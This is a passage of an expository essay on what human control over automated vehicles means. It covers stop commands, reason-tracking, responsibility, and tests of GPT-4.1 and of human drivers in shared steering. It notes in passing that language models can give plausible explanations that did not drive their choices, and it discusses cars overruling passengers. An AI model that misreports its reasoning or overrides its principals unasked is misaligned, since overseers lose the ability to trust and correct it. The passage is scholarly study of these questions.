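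The levels measure several different things. Levels 2 to 5 concern who makes suggestions and who approves them, Level 6 adds a time limit, and Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. The scale leaves out most of Nyholm's fifth dimension. A car that has begun to pull over and has told its passenger so is at Level 7 whether or not she can still cancel the stop. The scale also doesn't show whether she understands why the car is stopping, or whether the arrangement would still work if the network failed.

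A later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that Sheridan and Verplank wanted the levels to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and never meant them as guidance for designers. Shneiderman quotes Sheridan's surprise at how seriously people took the levels. He also quotes a 2012 US Defense Science Board report that found such levels unproductive as a basis for planning development.

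Shneiderman's main objection to a single line from human control to automation is that it implies more of one means less of the other. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* instead uses a square, with human control on one axis and automation on the other. A piano has high human control and low automation, and an airbag has the reverse, since nobody has time to decide whether to inflate it. A mousetrap has little of either. A surgical robot can have a lot of both, because its automation lets the surgeon make finer cuts in hard-to-reach places.

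The square also covers too much human control. Shneiderman's examples include the interlocks on aircraft that prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. Reverse thrust is useful on the runway but would be disastrous in the air. A car that disabled the lane stop while a lorry was close behind would apply the same idea.

Shneiderman criticizes SAE's levels for the same mistake as Sheridan and Verplank's. This is only partly fair, because SAE denies that its levels rank anything. The square improves on the line, but it still puts human control on one axis. The chauffeur and the assisted car would each need a single position on that axis, and there is no agreed way to decide from the scores above which is higher.

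### Being in control without controlling the car

All these accounts are about how much control a person has over a thing. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think that this is the wrong place to start. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is any state of the world, or set of such states, that somebody desires. Nobody controls whether they win the lottery, because nobody can win it reliably without cheating. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because although people who want the sun to rise always get what they want, it would rise anyway.

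Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goal the *entity*, which may be a person, a company or a whole country. They call whatever the entity uses to achieve the goal the *system*. For a robotaxi passenger, the system includes the car, her phone, the support staff and the other taxis in town. They set four requirements for being in control, and a passenger who smells smoke could fail any one of them.

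She must be able to set goals and change them. Ten minutes ago she wanted to get home, but now she wants to get out. If the car accepts only the destination she gave at the start of the trip, she can't give it the new goal.

Her system also needs a working *control loop* of sensing, deciding and intervening, a broader version of the engineers' feedback loop. She and the car share the sensing, since she smells the smoke while the car tracks the traffic. If the microphone is off and the car has no smoke detector, information about the smoke never reaches the part of the loop that decides how urgent the stop is.

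The third requirement is enough capacity to deal with disturbances. Chin and colleagues take this from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who called it *requisite variety*. A heater that cannot warm a room during a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. The five situations discussed earlier, from the cabin fire to the child's dropped toy, call for five different responses, but one button gives her only two options, to press it or not. Either the car must recognise the situation and choose the right response, or she needs more controls.

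Chin and colleagues distinguish between a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, and its effective variety, which is what it will do. A robotaxi's brakes can make an emergency stop, but if the car never brakes that hard when a passenger asks it to stop, that ability is of no use to her.

Finally, the goals of the system's parts must fit the entity's own goals wherever they affect each other. In Chin and colleagues' example, a delivery company needs its driver to want to arrive on time, but it doesn't matter whether he also wants to learn the guitar. A driverless car's aim of finding a safe place to stop fits the passenger's aim of getting out, at least if the place is close. The car company's aim of keeping its cars from blocking traffic may conflict with the passenger's.

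The last two requirements are in tension. Rules that keep the parts of a system from going wrong usually reduce what those parts can do, and extra freedom gives them more ways to go wrong. A lever that stops the car in its lane gives more capacity to an adult in a burning car, but also to a four-year-old. Chin and colleagues see Di Nucci's paradox as one example of this tension, because an organisation sometimes has to give up control over details to achieve its larger goals. They compare this to a shepherd controlling where the flock goes without controlling each sheep.

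On this definition, a person can be in control of one goal but not another. When Schwartz's Waymo halted short of the hotel, Schwartz could not make it go on. On Nyholm's dimensions, Schwartz had very little control over the car. But if an Uber was available a few minutes away, Schwartz was still in control of the goal of reaching the hotel. Chin and colleagues say their framework requires people to have control over the things they care about, not over AI systems.

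Conversely, a skilled driver in her own car scores 16 in the table, but if the motorway is completely blocked, she cannot reliably reach the airport by six o'clock. She still controls the car, but she is not in control of getting there on time. People can also lose control without anyone else gaining it, as passengers lost control of their journeys when Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan.

Some of this disagreement is about words, since Nyholm describes a relation between a person and a thing, while Chin and colleagues describe one between a person and her goals. The new definition is closer to what passengers care about, because most want to arrive and have no interest in operating a car. But it seems to let people gain control by wanting less. A passenger in a car that will not stop could give up wanting it to stop, and would then be achieving all her goals. Chin and colleagues partly answer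 this by counting the loss of the ability to set goals in some area of life as a loss of control. But applying that answer requires knowing whether she could have got the car to stop if she had still wanted it to, which is very close to Nyholm's fifth dimension.

The older question also matters to other road users. A driver stuck behind a stalled robotaxi needs somebody, inside the car or outside it, to be able to move it out of the lane, whether or not its passenger can find another way to her hotel.

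## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people can control what they do even when they could not have done anything else. In one of their examples, a learner driver decides to turn right and carefully steers the car that way. Her instructor has a second set of controls and would have made the car go right if she had started to turn any other way. He approves of the turn, so he never touches his controls.

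The learner has *guidance control*, because her own decision and steering make the car go right. She lacks *regulative control*, the power to bring about either of two alternatives, because the car would have gone right whatever she tried. Fischer and Ravizza hold that guidance control is enough for moral responsibility. If she knows that the street on the right is for buses only, she is to blame for driving into it, even though the instructor would have taken her there anyway.

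A stop button gives a robotaxi passenger some regulative control, since she can end the trip or let it go on, but she does not guide the car in either case. Most of the powers compared so far, such as intervening, stopping the car and taking back a decision, are regulative. Who has guidance control depends on the process that actually moves the car and on whether that process responds to people's reasons.

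### Responding to reasons, and doing so as oneself

Fischer and Ravizza use *mechanism* to mean the process that leads to an action, such as deliberation or habit. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain that a mechanism gives a person guidance control if it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances where the person has strong reasons to act differently, it would lead them to recognise those reasons and act on them. If a pedestrian had stepped off the kerb, the learner would have seen a reason to brake, and braked. An agoraphobic who sees somebody in trouble in the street may recognise an equally strong reason to help, but their phobia keeps them indoors.

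Imagining the pedestrian helps us describe something about how the learner is actually driving, much as we can call a glass fragile without dropping it. The learner doesn't need the power to bring about the imagined situation. For the same reason, the instructor does not take away her guidance control. He would change the outcome if she tried to turn left, but he plays no part in the process that turns the car right.

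A mechanism is a person's own if the person has taken responsibility for it. To do so, they must believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame them for the effects. Somebody who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for that method and cannot blame the coin. Brainwashing fails this condition because, although the behaviour it produces may respond to reasons, those reasons are somebody else's.

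### The tracking condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditions to people and machines together. They count an automated system as part of the mechanism through which people act, so the mechanism behind a robotaxi's stop includes the passenger, the software, the support staff and the company's rules. They want to explain "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, and they think their account also fits cars. They turn ownership into the tracing condition, which requires somebody who understands the system and can answer for it.

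The *tracking condition* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however much software and machinery lies between people and the effects. People must also be able to demonstrate and verify that it does. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, include everyday intentions and plans among these reasons, so a passenger's need for a toilet counts as one.

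The condition takes its form from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which requires a belief to follow the fact, so that you would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final and Federer is about to beat Nadal. You fetch a coffee, come back to see Federer serving for the match, and switch off, sure that he has won. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing last year's final between the same two players. Play resumes later and Federer does win. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know he had won, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

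Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to follow two things in this way:

1. If the relevant facts were different, the system would register the difference.
2. If people's reasons were different, in a way that called for different behaviour, the system would behave differently.

Let *A*(*r*, *f*) be what the car does when the passenger's reason is *r* and the facts on the road are *f*, and let *A*\*(*r*, *f*) be what that reason and those facts call for. The car behaves well on a trip if *A* equals *A*\* for that trip's reason and facts. It tracks only if the two would also have matched for the other reasons and facts that could easily have arisen. No system matches every time, so somebody has to decide how reliable it must be, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect the answer to depend on the system's purpose. They think a care robot, for example, should respond more to a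 user's distress than a shop robot should.

A good record does not prove that a system tracks human reasons. In one well-known case, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without error on new pictures, but it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

### One order, four reasons

To apply the tracking condition to the stop command, the table keeps the words "stop the car" fixed and changes only the passenger's reason for saying them. In every row, the car is on a motorway with a free shoulder and a rest stop ten kilometres ahead. In the last row, she is joking about her friend's choice of music.

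| Her reason | What it calls for | Car that always brakes at once | Car that always pulls over | Car that asks why as it slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toilet | The rest stop | Stops in the lane | Stops on the shoulder | Drives to the rest stop |
| Illness | Medical help | Stops in the lane | Stops on the shoulder | Gets help, if she can answer |
| Fire | A fast exit, clear of traffic | Stops in the lane | Stops on the shoulder | Brakes harder, stops on the shoulder |
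| Joke | Nothing | Stops in the lane | Stops on the shoulder | Drives on |

The car that always brakes at once follows the passenger's instruction but responds the same way whatever her reason for giving it. It does not adjust to the traffic either, and stops in the lane even if a lorry is close behind. The car that always pulls over does adjust to the traffic, because it waits for a gap, but it also responds the same way whatever her reason.

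A fixed response can still be right most of the time. If most passengers who tell a car to stop want a toilet, a car that always drives to the rest stop will usually do what they want. But it isn't responding to each passenger's reason for stopping, just as the classifier that labelled images "wolf" was responding to snow in the background rather than to the animal.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the tracking condition to the whole system, including the people in it, the road and the law, so a machine with a poor grasp of human motives can still belong to a system that tracks them. A Cybercab passenger who smells smoke and pulls the door lever instead of pressing the button has distinguished an emergency from an ordinary stop so that the car doesn't have to, at least at lower speeds. Support staff can make finer distinctions by asking what is wrong, but only while the connection works.

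Road design can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles, which would keep cyclists away from cars that handle them poorly. Similarly, emergency bays every 500 metres would make the stop command less dangerous on a motorway without a shoulder. At 120 km/h the next bay would never be more than 15 seconds away, so a car that could not distinguish a fire from a passenger's need for a toilet would do less harm.

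### From "brake now" to "get home safely"

A person usually has several reasons for one action, each serving a broader one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a car that steers right because its driver wants to leave the motorway. She wants to get home and go to bed early, so that she sleeps well and does her job well the next day. All of these reasons explain why the car turned.

They place such reasons on a scale from *proximal* to *distal*. Proximal reasons are close to a single action and too simple to break down further, such as the intention to brake. Distal reasons are more complex, usually lie further from the action in time, and affect it only through more proximal ones. A reason's place on the scale depends only on this order, so somebody on Earth who wants a Mars rover to steer away from a crater has a proximal reason, even though the rover responds about 14 minutes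 later.

The scale extends an older model of driving. In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided the driver's task into the strategic, tactical and operational levels that SAE also uses. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this model's standard for control is too low. Somebody who had only chosen the destination would have strategic control, however little they understood of what the car did next. Software could also count as a controller, although only people can bear responsibility. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore add norms and values beyond Michon's levels, along with the people who hold them.

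| Reason | Level | Who typically holds it |
|---|---|---|
| "Brake now" | Operational | Driver, or passenger giving an order |
| "Pull over before the tunnel" | Tactical | Driver or passenger |
| "Get home safely" | Strategic | Driver or passenger |
| "No stopping here except in an emergency" | Norm | Legislators |
| "Nobody should get hurt" | Value | Society |

A car can respond well to a driver's immediate, or proximal, reasons without responding to the plan behind the trip. In 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a lorry that was crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. The car would have slowed down if he had braked and turned if he had steered, so it was responsive to his proximal reasons. But he also planned to arrive safely, and the car failed to detect the lorry and could not work out that he was not going to step in. If it had been able to work that out, it could have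 slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane after he ignored its warnings.

The driver had stopped carrying out his plan, and the car could not carry it out for him. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a *control gap*. They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control, because a car that detected an inattentive driver and stopped safely would track his reasons better than one that waited for him to brake.

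They also sketch a simple policy for a car that faces conflicting reasons:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, respond to the most proximal.

If a lorry is close behind when the passenger says "stop", braking at once conflicts with getting home safely, so the first rule excludes it. Pulling onto the shoulder is allowed, and the car does that instead. In a story by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, Lucy is driving manually through thick fog when her car overrides her steering to swerve around a wreck she has not seen. The override serves her own plan of getting home. John wants to drive past the same wreck, but his car takes over, pulls in and tells him to help, because the policy ranks a legal duty to rescue above his plans. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer John's car as an illustration and do not recommend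 it.

Taken literally, the policy gives old plans too much priority over new ones. Suppose a passenger on her way home sees a friend on the pavement and says "stop". Her order conflicts with the more distal plan of being home by six, so the car drives on. A human taxi driver would realise she had changed her plan. The car therefore needs to tell whether an order serves the passenger's plan, defeats it by mistake or replaces it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that other policies could put some proximal reasons first and leave people freer to do as they like.

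### Tracking when nobody can intervene

The tracking condition does not explicitly require a stop button. A car that detects smoke, understands speech, infers its passengers' intentions correctly and always does what their reasons call for would seem to meet the condition even if nobody could override it. Its passenger would be in a worse position than the learner with the instructor beside her, since the learner at least steers. Many people would consider this passenger a captive, though a well-treated one. In the weapons debate, the philosopher Peter Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell make a related demand that a person take a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

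Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that people can be in control without acting close to the effect in space or time. An engineer who sets lift doors to reopen when they touch somebody still has some control over those doors years later. They also treat tracking as only one necessary condition. Another is tracing, which requires that there always be people, somewhere between design and use, who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes.

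This is a good answer to anyone who wants a human to operate the controls every time. It is less convincing for the captive passenger, because the people who prevent bad outcomes could all be engineers who finished their work years ago. The tracking condition can address part of this worry. The woman who sees her attacker at the kerb has a reason that no camera can detect, so a car that gives her no way to communicate it will not track it. This supports giving her a microphone or a button to inform the car, but not giving her the final decision. She may also want to decide for herself when to get out. If that is a relevant reason, a car that never lets her decide fails to track it, but the tracking condition does not specify which reasons are relevant.

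The practical case for an override is stronger, because no real car tracks human reasons perfectly. If a car misreads one request in a hundred and the passenger can correct nine in ten of those mistakes, one request in a thousand ends in an uncorrected mistake. To do without the override, the makers would have to show that the car alone makes about as few mistakes, and tests of tracking are still at an early stage.

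### Testing a model with a cyclist ahead

One way to test whether an AI model's decision responds to reasons is to change the reasons and see whether the decision changes. This is better than asking the model why it made the decision, since language models can give plausible reasons that had no influence on what they chose. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *CARE-Drive* on models that take both images and text. The models had to decide whether a car stuck behind a slow cyclist should overtake across a double solid line, which is illegal. The case comes from a video of a Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist for a long time, although the opposite lane was empty.

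The reasons came from earlier interviews, reported in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 specialists, 12 from universities and six from industry, what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, obeying the rules, efficiency, comfort, fairness and local custom. Several specialists treated traffic rules as a moral baseline, while one thought a car should break the speed limit when keeping to it was more dangerous. Still, a clear majority said the car should overtake the cyclist.

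In the first stage of CARE-Drive, each model received a picture of the road and the information that the car had been behind the cyclist for 24 seconds, with no other traffic. Some prompts gave only this task, and others added the 13 reasons. Some also told the model to reason step by step, or to compare the two options before choosing. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions chose to overtake in 30 runs.

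| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons given | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons given | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, comparing both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Adding the reasons clearly changed the models' decisions, but it is less clear that the models weighed them. The added text told the models to put avoiding physical harm first and to balance the remaining considerations, including legality, against each other. A model allowed to balance the law against comfort will sometimes break the law, but this may show only that it follows instructions. The 13 reasons always appeared together, so the test cannot separate their effects. The researchers also used this stage to pick the set-up that best matched the specialists, so the perfect score partly reflects that choice.

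For the second stage they kept GPT-4.1 with the instruction to compare both options, and added an oncoming car. They varied the time to a collision with that car, whether another car was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had followed the cyclist, and whether the model had to keep its explanation short. That makes 120 combinations, with 30 runs of each. A statistical model fitted to the results gives these chances of overtaking:

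| Change from the baseline | Chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Baseline: 1.7 seconds to collision, nobody behind, no hurry, 12 seconds behind the cyclist, explanation of any length | 12.4% |
| 8.5 seconds to collision | 74.3% |
| Another car behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist | 11.9% |
| Short explanation | 0.2% |

The baseline figure comes from the fitted model. In the actual runs, GPT-4.1 almost never overtook with 1.7 seconds to spare.

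Some of GPT-4.1's behavior looks like tracking. It overtook far more often when it had more time, as a careful driver would. But it was less likely to overtake when the passenger was in a hurry, even though efficiency was one of the stated reasons. Tracking requires the decision to change in the right direction, so the model may be sensitive to the passenger's hurry without tracking it. The time spent behind the cyclist had no detectable effect, although cyclists become uncomfortable when a car follows them closely for long.

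The instruction to be brief is the most worrying factor, because it is no reason to stay behind a cyclist. The fitted equation is

log-odds of overtaking = −1.95 + 3.02*T* + 1.33*B* − 0.87*H* − 0.05*F* − 4.18*L*,

where *T* and *F* are the time to collision and the time behind the cyclist, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *B*, *H* and *L* equal 1 if there is a car behind, a passenger in a hurry and a limit on length. With the most time available, a request for a short explanation cuts the chance of overtaking from 74% to about 4%. It changes the odds by a factor of 66, compared with 20 for the whole range of time to collision.

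In an earlier check by the same researchers, GPT-4.1 with no limit on the length of its explanations overtook more often with a car 8.5 seconds from collision (93% of runs) than on an empty road (77%). With short explanations, it overtook in 97% of runs on an empty road and 0% with the other car, which makes more sense. Short answers also took 4 to 6 seconds instead of 17 to 20. At 120 km/h, a car that took 17 seconds to decide how to respond to "stop" would travel more than half a kilometre before acting.

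Suryana and colleagues did not test newer models. They left out GPT-5.2, which was already available, because of cost and limited access. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how current models would decide, though the method would work on any of them.

Testers could do the same with the stop command, keeping the words fixed, changing only the signs of fire, illness, a full bladder or a joke, and counting how often the car's response changed as it should. They would need many more runs, because a car that makes no mistakes in 30 runs could still have a true error rate as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. To show that the car misreads fewer than one fire in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 runs without a mistake, and the result would apply only to the kinds of fire they had thought to include.

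### Two ways of sharing a steering wheel

Tests on people instead measure whether drivers feel in control and whether that feeling matches what happens. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car stayed at 50 km/h, and the drivers could only steer. On each run of about 100 seconds, they had to overtake slower vehicles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. At some point the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash.

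The study compared two ways of dividing the steering. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation turn the wheel together, and the driver feels the automation's push. In *traded control*, the automation gives way as soon as the driver pushes hard enough, and gradually takes over again once the driver has let go for more than a second. Each driver completed one run without automation and four in each mode. After every run, they rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed with statements about control, responsibility and whether the car understood their intentions.

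Shared control did better than traded control on several measures. Drivers reacted sooner to the failure, by about 1.3 standard deviations, used less peak force and came less close to hitting the motorcyclist. They also rated it higher for control, safety and trust, although George and colleagues treat those comparisons as exploratory. Some of the gap in reaction time may come from how reactions were measured. The study counted a reaction in shared control as starting when the driver and automation pushed against each other, and in traded control as starting when the driver pushed hard enough to take over.

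George and colleagues found little relation between drivers' ratings and their behaviour. They had predicted 15 links between the two and confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted later reported having more control. With only 24 people, mostly from one university, the study could easily have missed weaker links.

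George and colleagues point out that the car's automation followed a pre-recorded path and never adapted to the driver. A high rating meant that the path happened to suit the driver, which is not evidence that the automation would have taken a different path if the driver had wanted one. A robotaxi company could make the same mistake by treating passengers' reports that they felt understood as proof of tracking.

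### Adding up several people's reasons

Tracking gets harder when the relevant people want different things. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, scored four ways of dealing with a slow cyclist in simulation: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind. Each option got a score between 0 and 1 from three points of view. The policymaker's score, *F*₁, falls as the car strays from its lane. The driver's score, *F*₂, falls with time stuck behind the cyclist. The cyclist's score, *F*₃, falls when the car comes too close or follows for too long. The total is

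*S* = *B*(*w*₁*F*₁ + *w*₂*F*₂ + *w*₃*F*₃),

where the weights *w* say how much each person counts and *B* is a penalty for unequal weights.

With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap ranked first and staying behind ranked last. Few cyclists would be happy with that ranking, which depends on how the formulas turn closeness and delay into numbers. Giving the cyclist more weight favoured the widest gap, and giving the policymaker more weight favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights could change which option ranked first.

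The penalty is meant to stop designers from ignoring anybody, but it does this only when somebody's weight is zero. *B* is then zero, so every option scores zero and none wins. For any other weights, *B* scales all four totals equally and cannot change their order, so a cyclist with a weight of 0.01 has almost no influence on which option wins. A similar sum for the stop command would need one weight for the passenger who wants to get out and another for the driver close behind, and the designers would have to get both from outside the formula.

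## Whose reasons count, and when the car may overrule its passenger

Choosing those weights requires first deciding whose reasons to count. Besides the driver, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio include designers, policy-makers and society, because signs, traffic lights and even informal customs reflect these groups' intentions. At least five parties have reasons that bear on a stop command.

| Who | What they have at stake |
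|---|---|
| The passenger who gives the order | Getting out, and usually also staying unhurt |
| Other passengers | Reaching their destination, or escaping the same danger |
| People on the road | Not hitting the stopped car or getting stuck behind it |
| The operating company | Clear lanes, its permit, few claims for damages |
| The lawmaker | Rules that work for everybody, such as a ban on stopping in tunnels |

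These reasons often support the same action. The UN has models of a "competent and careful" driver for events such as another car cutting in, and everyone is better off if the automated car avoids the crash. Suryana and colleagues, whose interviews supplied the 13 reasons in the cyclist test, contrast such events with a crossing where the car has a poor view. Slowing down there protects pedestrians but delays traffic. A human driver can decide each case as it arises, but a robotaxi company has to decide in advance for every car it runs. If the company lets frightened passengers out where the car would otherwise drive on, it has to do the same for everyone who claims to be frightened.

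Passengers can also disagree with each other. If one of two adults wants to get out and the other wants to catch a flight, a vote ends in a tie. But stopping in a safe place delays the second passenger by a few minutes, while driving on keeps the first in the car against her will. Either of them should probably be able to stop the car, just as a human taxi driver would let one out and take the other on to the airport.

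### A stop command in a tunnel

Suppose a passenger wants to get out now, but the car is travelling through a tunnel at 80 km/h and the company wants the lane clear. There is a lay-by 600 metres ahead, the tunnel ends after 1.8 kilometres, and the law forbids stopping inside except in an emergency. Braking hard would stop the car in its lane in about three seconds. If the car keeps its speed and then brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it can stop in the lay-by after about 33 seconds, or just outside the tunnel after about 87.

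People in the vehicles behind have a strong claim against the car stopping in the lane, since they could hit it or get trapped behind it. The remaining options are the lay-by and the open road, which are 54 seconds apart.

The company wants the lane kept clear for two reasons. Blocked lanes bring complaints and may put its permit at risk, which is the company's own commercial concern. They also endanger other drivers, but a designer who has already counted that danger on the drivers' behalf should not count it again for the company. A car stopped in the lay-by blocks no lane, so both reasons are much weaker there.

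Counting one danger several times can change the result. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) lets designers add as many people as they like to a weighted sum like the one for the cyclist. Suppose they give the passenger, the company, the lawmaker and the drivers behind a quarter of the weight each. The passenger scores the lay-by 1 and driving on 0. The other three score driving on 1 and the lay-by 0.5, each for the same reason, that pulling in and out of a lay-by is a hazard. Driving on then scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.625. But if the designers count the hazard once, giving it half the weight and the passenger the other half, the lay-by scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.5.

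The ban on stopping has an exception for emergencies, and often only the passenger knows whether there is one. If she has simply changed her mind about the trip, the car should drive out of the tunnel, which delays her by less than a minute. If she is having an asthma attack and her inhaler is in the boot, the lay-by is better. Smoke in the cabin is a harder case, and the right choice depends a lot on whether she can still breathe. The lay-by gets her out 54 seconds sooner, but a burning car is more dangerous to everyone else inside a tunnel than outside it, so the people behind her now have a reason to want the car to keep going.

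Suryana and colleagues propose putting safety first and letting a car depart from a traffic rule when following it strictly would undermine something important. Their proposal supports stopping in the lay-by for the asthma attack, whether or not a court would call it an emergency. It does not settle what the car should do in the fire case, where the passenger's safety conflicts with other people's.

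### What moves the passenger and what counts in favour of stopping

The lay-by came out as the best choice once the designers counted a fact about the road instead of three parties' wishes. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, must concern facts of this kind. He points out that other writers use "reasons" loosely for intentions, plans, goals and norms. Designers need to know which of these a system should follow, because people's intentions can conflict with their goals, and their plans with what they have reason to do.

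A *motivating reason* is what a person acts on. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave an influential account of it as a mental state, a belief paired with a desire. A *normative reason* counts in favour of an act whether or not anyone notices it, and most philosophers take such reasons to be facts. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

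People can be wrong about the facts or about what the facts count in favour of. A passenger who says "stop" because she smells smoke has the facts wrong if the smell comes from a bonfire in a field. One who wants to stop in a live lane to photograph the sunset may have the facts right but badly overrate how much the photograph matters. A passenger can also have a good reason to keep going that doesn't motivate her at all, like one who says "stop" on a level crossing without noticing the rails.

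Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition must concern normative reasons because of its origins in Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility. A drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the high and believes the drug will provide it, but she can't act on her good reasons for giving up the drug. A hypnotised person also acts on beliefs and desires. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, both of them would be in control. The theory must therefore concern normative reasons, and so must a tracking condition whose plausibility comes from that theory.

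Some philosophers, following Bernard Williams, think that a person's normative reasons depend on what motivates her. Veluwenkamp replies that several of them appeal to what she would want under ideal conditions, so on their view a system should still not track her actual wishes. Others accept that a villain with no wish to be good has no reason to be good. Even if they are right, he says, his argument still shows that the tracking condition relies on an assumption.

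The argument is hard to apply to design when a bad decision seems to be a person's own business. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to drive him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. He has strong normative reasons not to go, but Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse. Yet it seems right for a car to refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. Siebert and colleagues have proposed that designers set explicit moral boundaries for a system, much like an operational design domain. Kozlovski suggests that such boundaries could keep the car off lawns except in emergencies and prevent it from evaluating its passenger's choice of destination.

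Veluwenkamp could answer that whether the gambler has reason to go is a separate question from whether the car's makers have reason to let it take him. The gambler's right to decide where he goes may be a normative reason for the car to take him, even if he has no good reason to go. This answer seems correct, but it needs an account of which mistakes people have a right to make, and the tracking condition does not include one.

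In practice, the two kinds of reason differ less than they seem to. The passenger often knows things that the car doesn't, so a car designed to track normative reasons would still have to rely on what she tells it for most of them.

### Whose control the car is under

Normative reasons create a difficulty for anyone who wants tracking to show who is responsible. A man who visits his mother because she is his mother has an *agent-relative* reason, one that his neighbour lacks. If his reason is only that the visit will produce a certain amount of happiness, it is *agent-neutral*, and anybody in a position to produce that happiness has the same reason. According to classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp argues as follows:

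1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible if a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that role.
4. So the account is incompatible with any view on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

For the first premise, he imagines a definition on which a weapon is under meaningful human control if it always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. The aim may be admirable, but if the weapon kills somebody unjustly, the definition does not help identify who is responsible. He takes the second premise from defenders of the tracking condition, some of whom hold that drivers are responsible for what a car does to the extent that it responds to their intentions.

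The motorway case illustrates the third. Suppose the car keeps moving because braking in its lane would endanger the driver of a lorry close behind. The passenger, the remote assistant and the engineers all share this reason, so the car's response to it cannot show which of them controls the car.

Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Defenders of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but would then lose the support of theories of individual responsibility. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and leave that to the tracing condition, which requires a person who understands the system and can answer for it. He prefers this last option. It probably gives up the least, but it makes tracking more a test of whether a system behaves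 well than of whether a person controls it, since a car could respond to every relevant fact on the road without following anyone's instructions.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, try to preserve the link between tracking and responsibility. They argue that people who set the terms for an AI agent in advance have many of their reasons because of their roles. In their example, the head of a research group has an AI agent that handles her correspondence. Her membership of an institution gives her a reason to protect unpublished work, and her role as a supervisor gives her a reason to make time for students. Confidentiality may ultimately rest on reasons that everybody has, but she includes it in her instructions to the agent because of her position. An agent that follows those instructions therefore tracks her reasons in particular.

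Appealing to a person's role works well for someone with a demanding job, but a passenger has few duties. She ought to wear her seat belt, pay the fare and leave the steering wheel alone, and none of these duties helps the car decide what to do when she says "stop". Her most important reasons for stopping, such as smoke or an asthma attack, apply to her because she needs to breathe, and would apply just as much if she were driving.

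A passenger also has reasons that come from her other roles. If her child's nursery calls to say that he has a fever, she has a reason to turn round because she is his mother. But the car would need information about the call. And if the boy's father were in the next seat, he would have the same kind of reason, so we could not tell from their roles which of them the car was obeying.

The people with substantial roles are mostly outside the car. German law gives the technical supervisor specific duties, and an operating company has duties to its passengers and to everyone else on the road. The reply implies that if the car tracks the reasons that come with those roles, it is mainly under the control of the people and companies that hold them, which may well be true of today's robotaxis. But Baum and colleagues restrict their account to a single person who oversees one or more systems. They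 leave out oversight shared by several people or held by an institution, and a robotaxi usually involves both.

### Protecting other people and protecting the passenger

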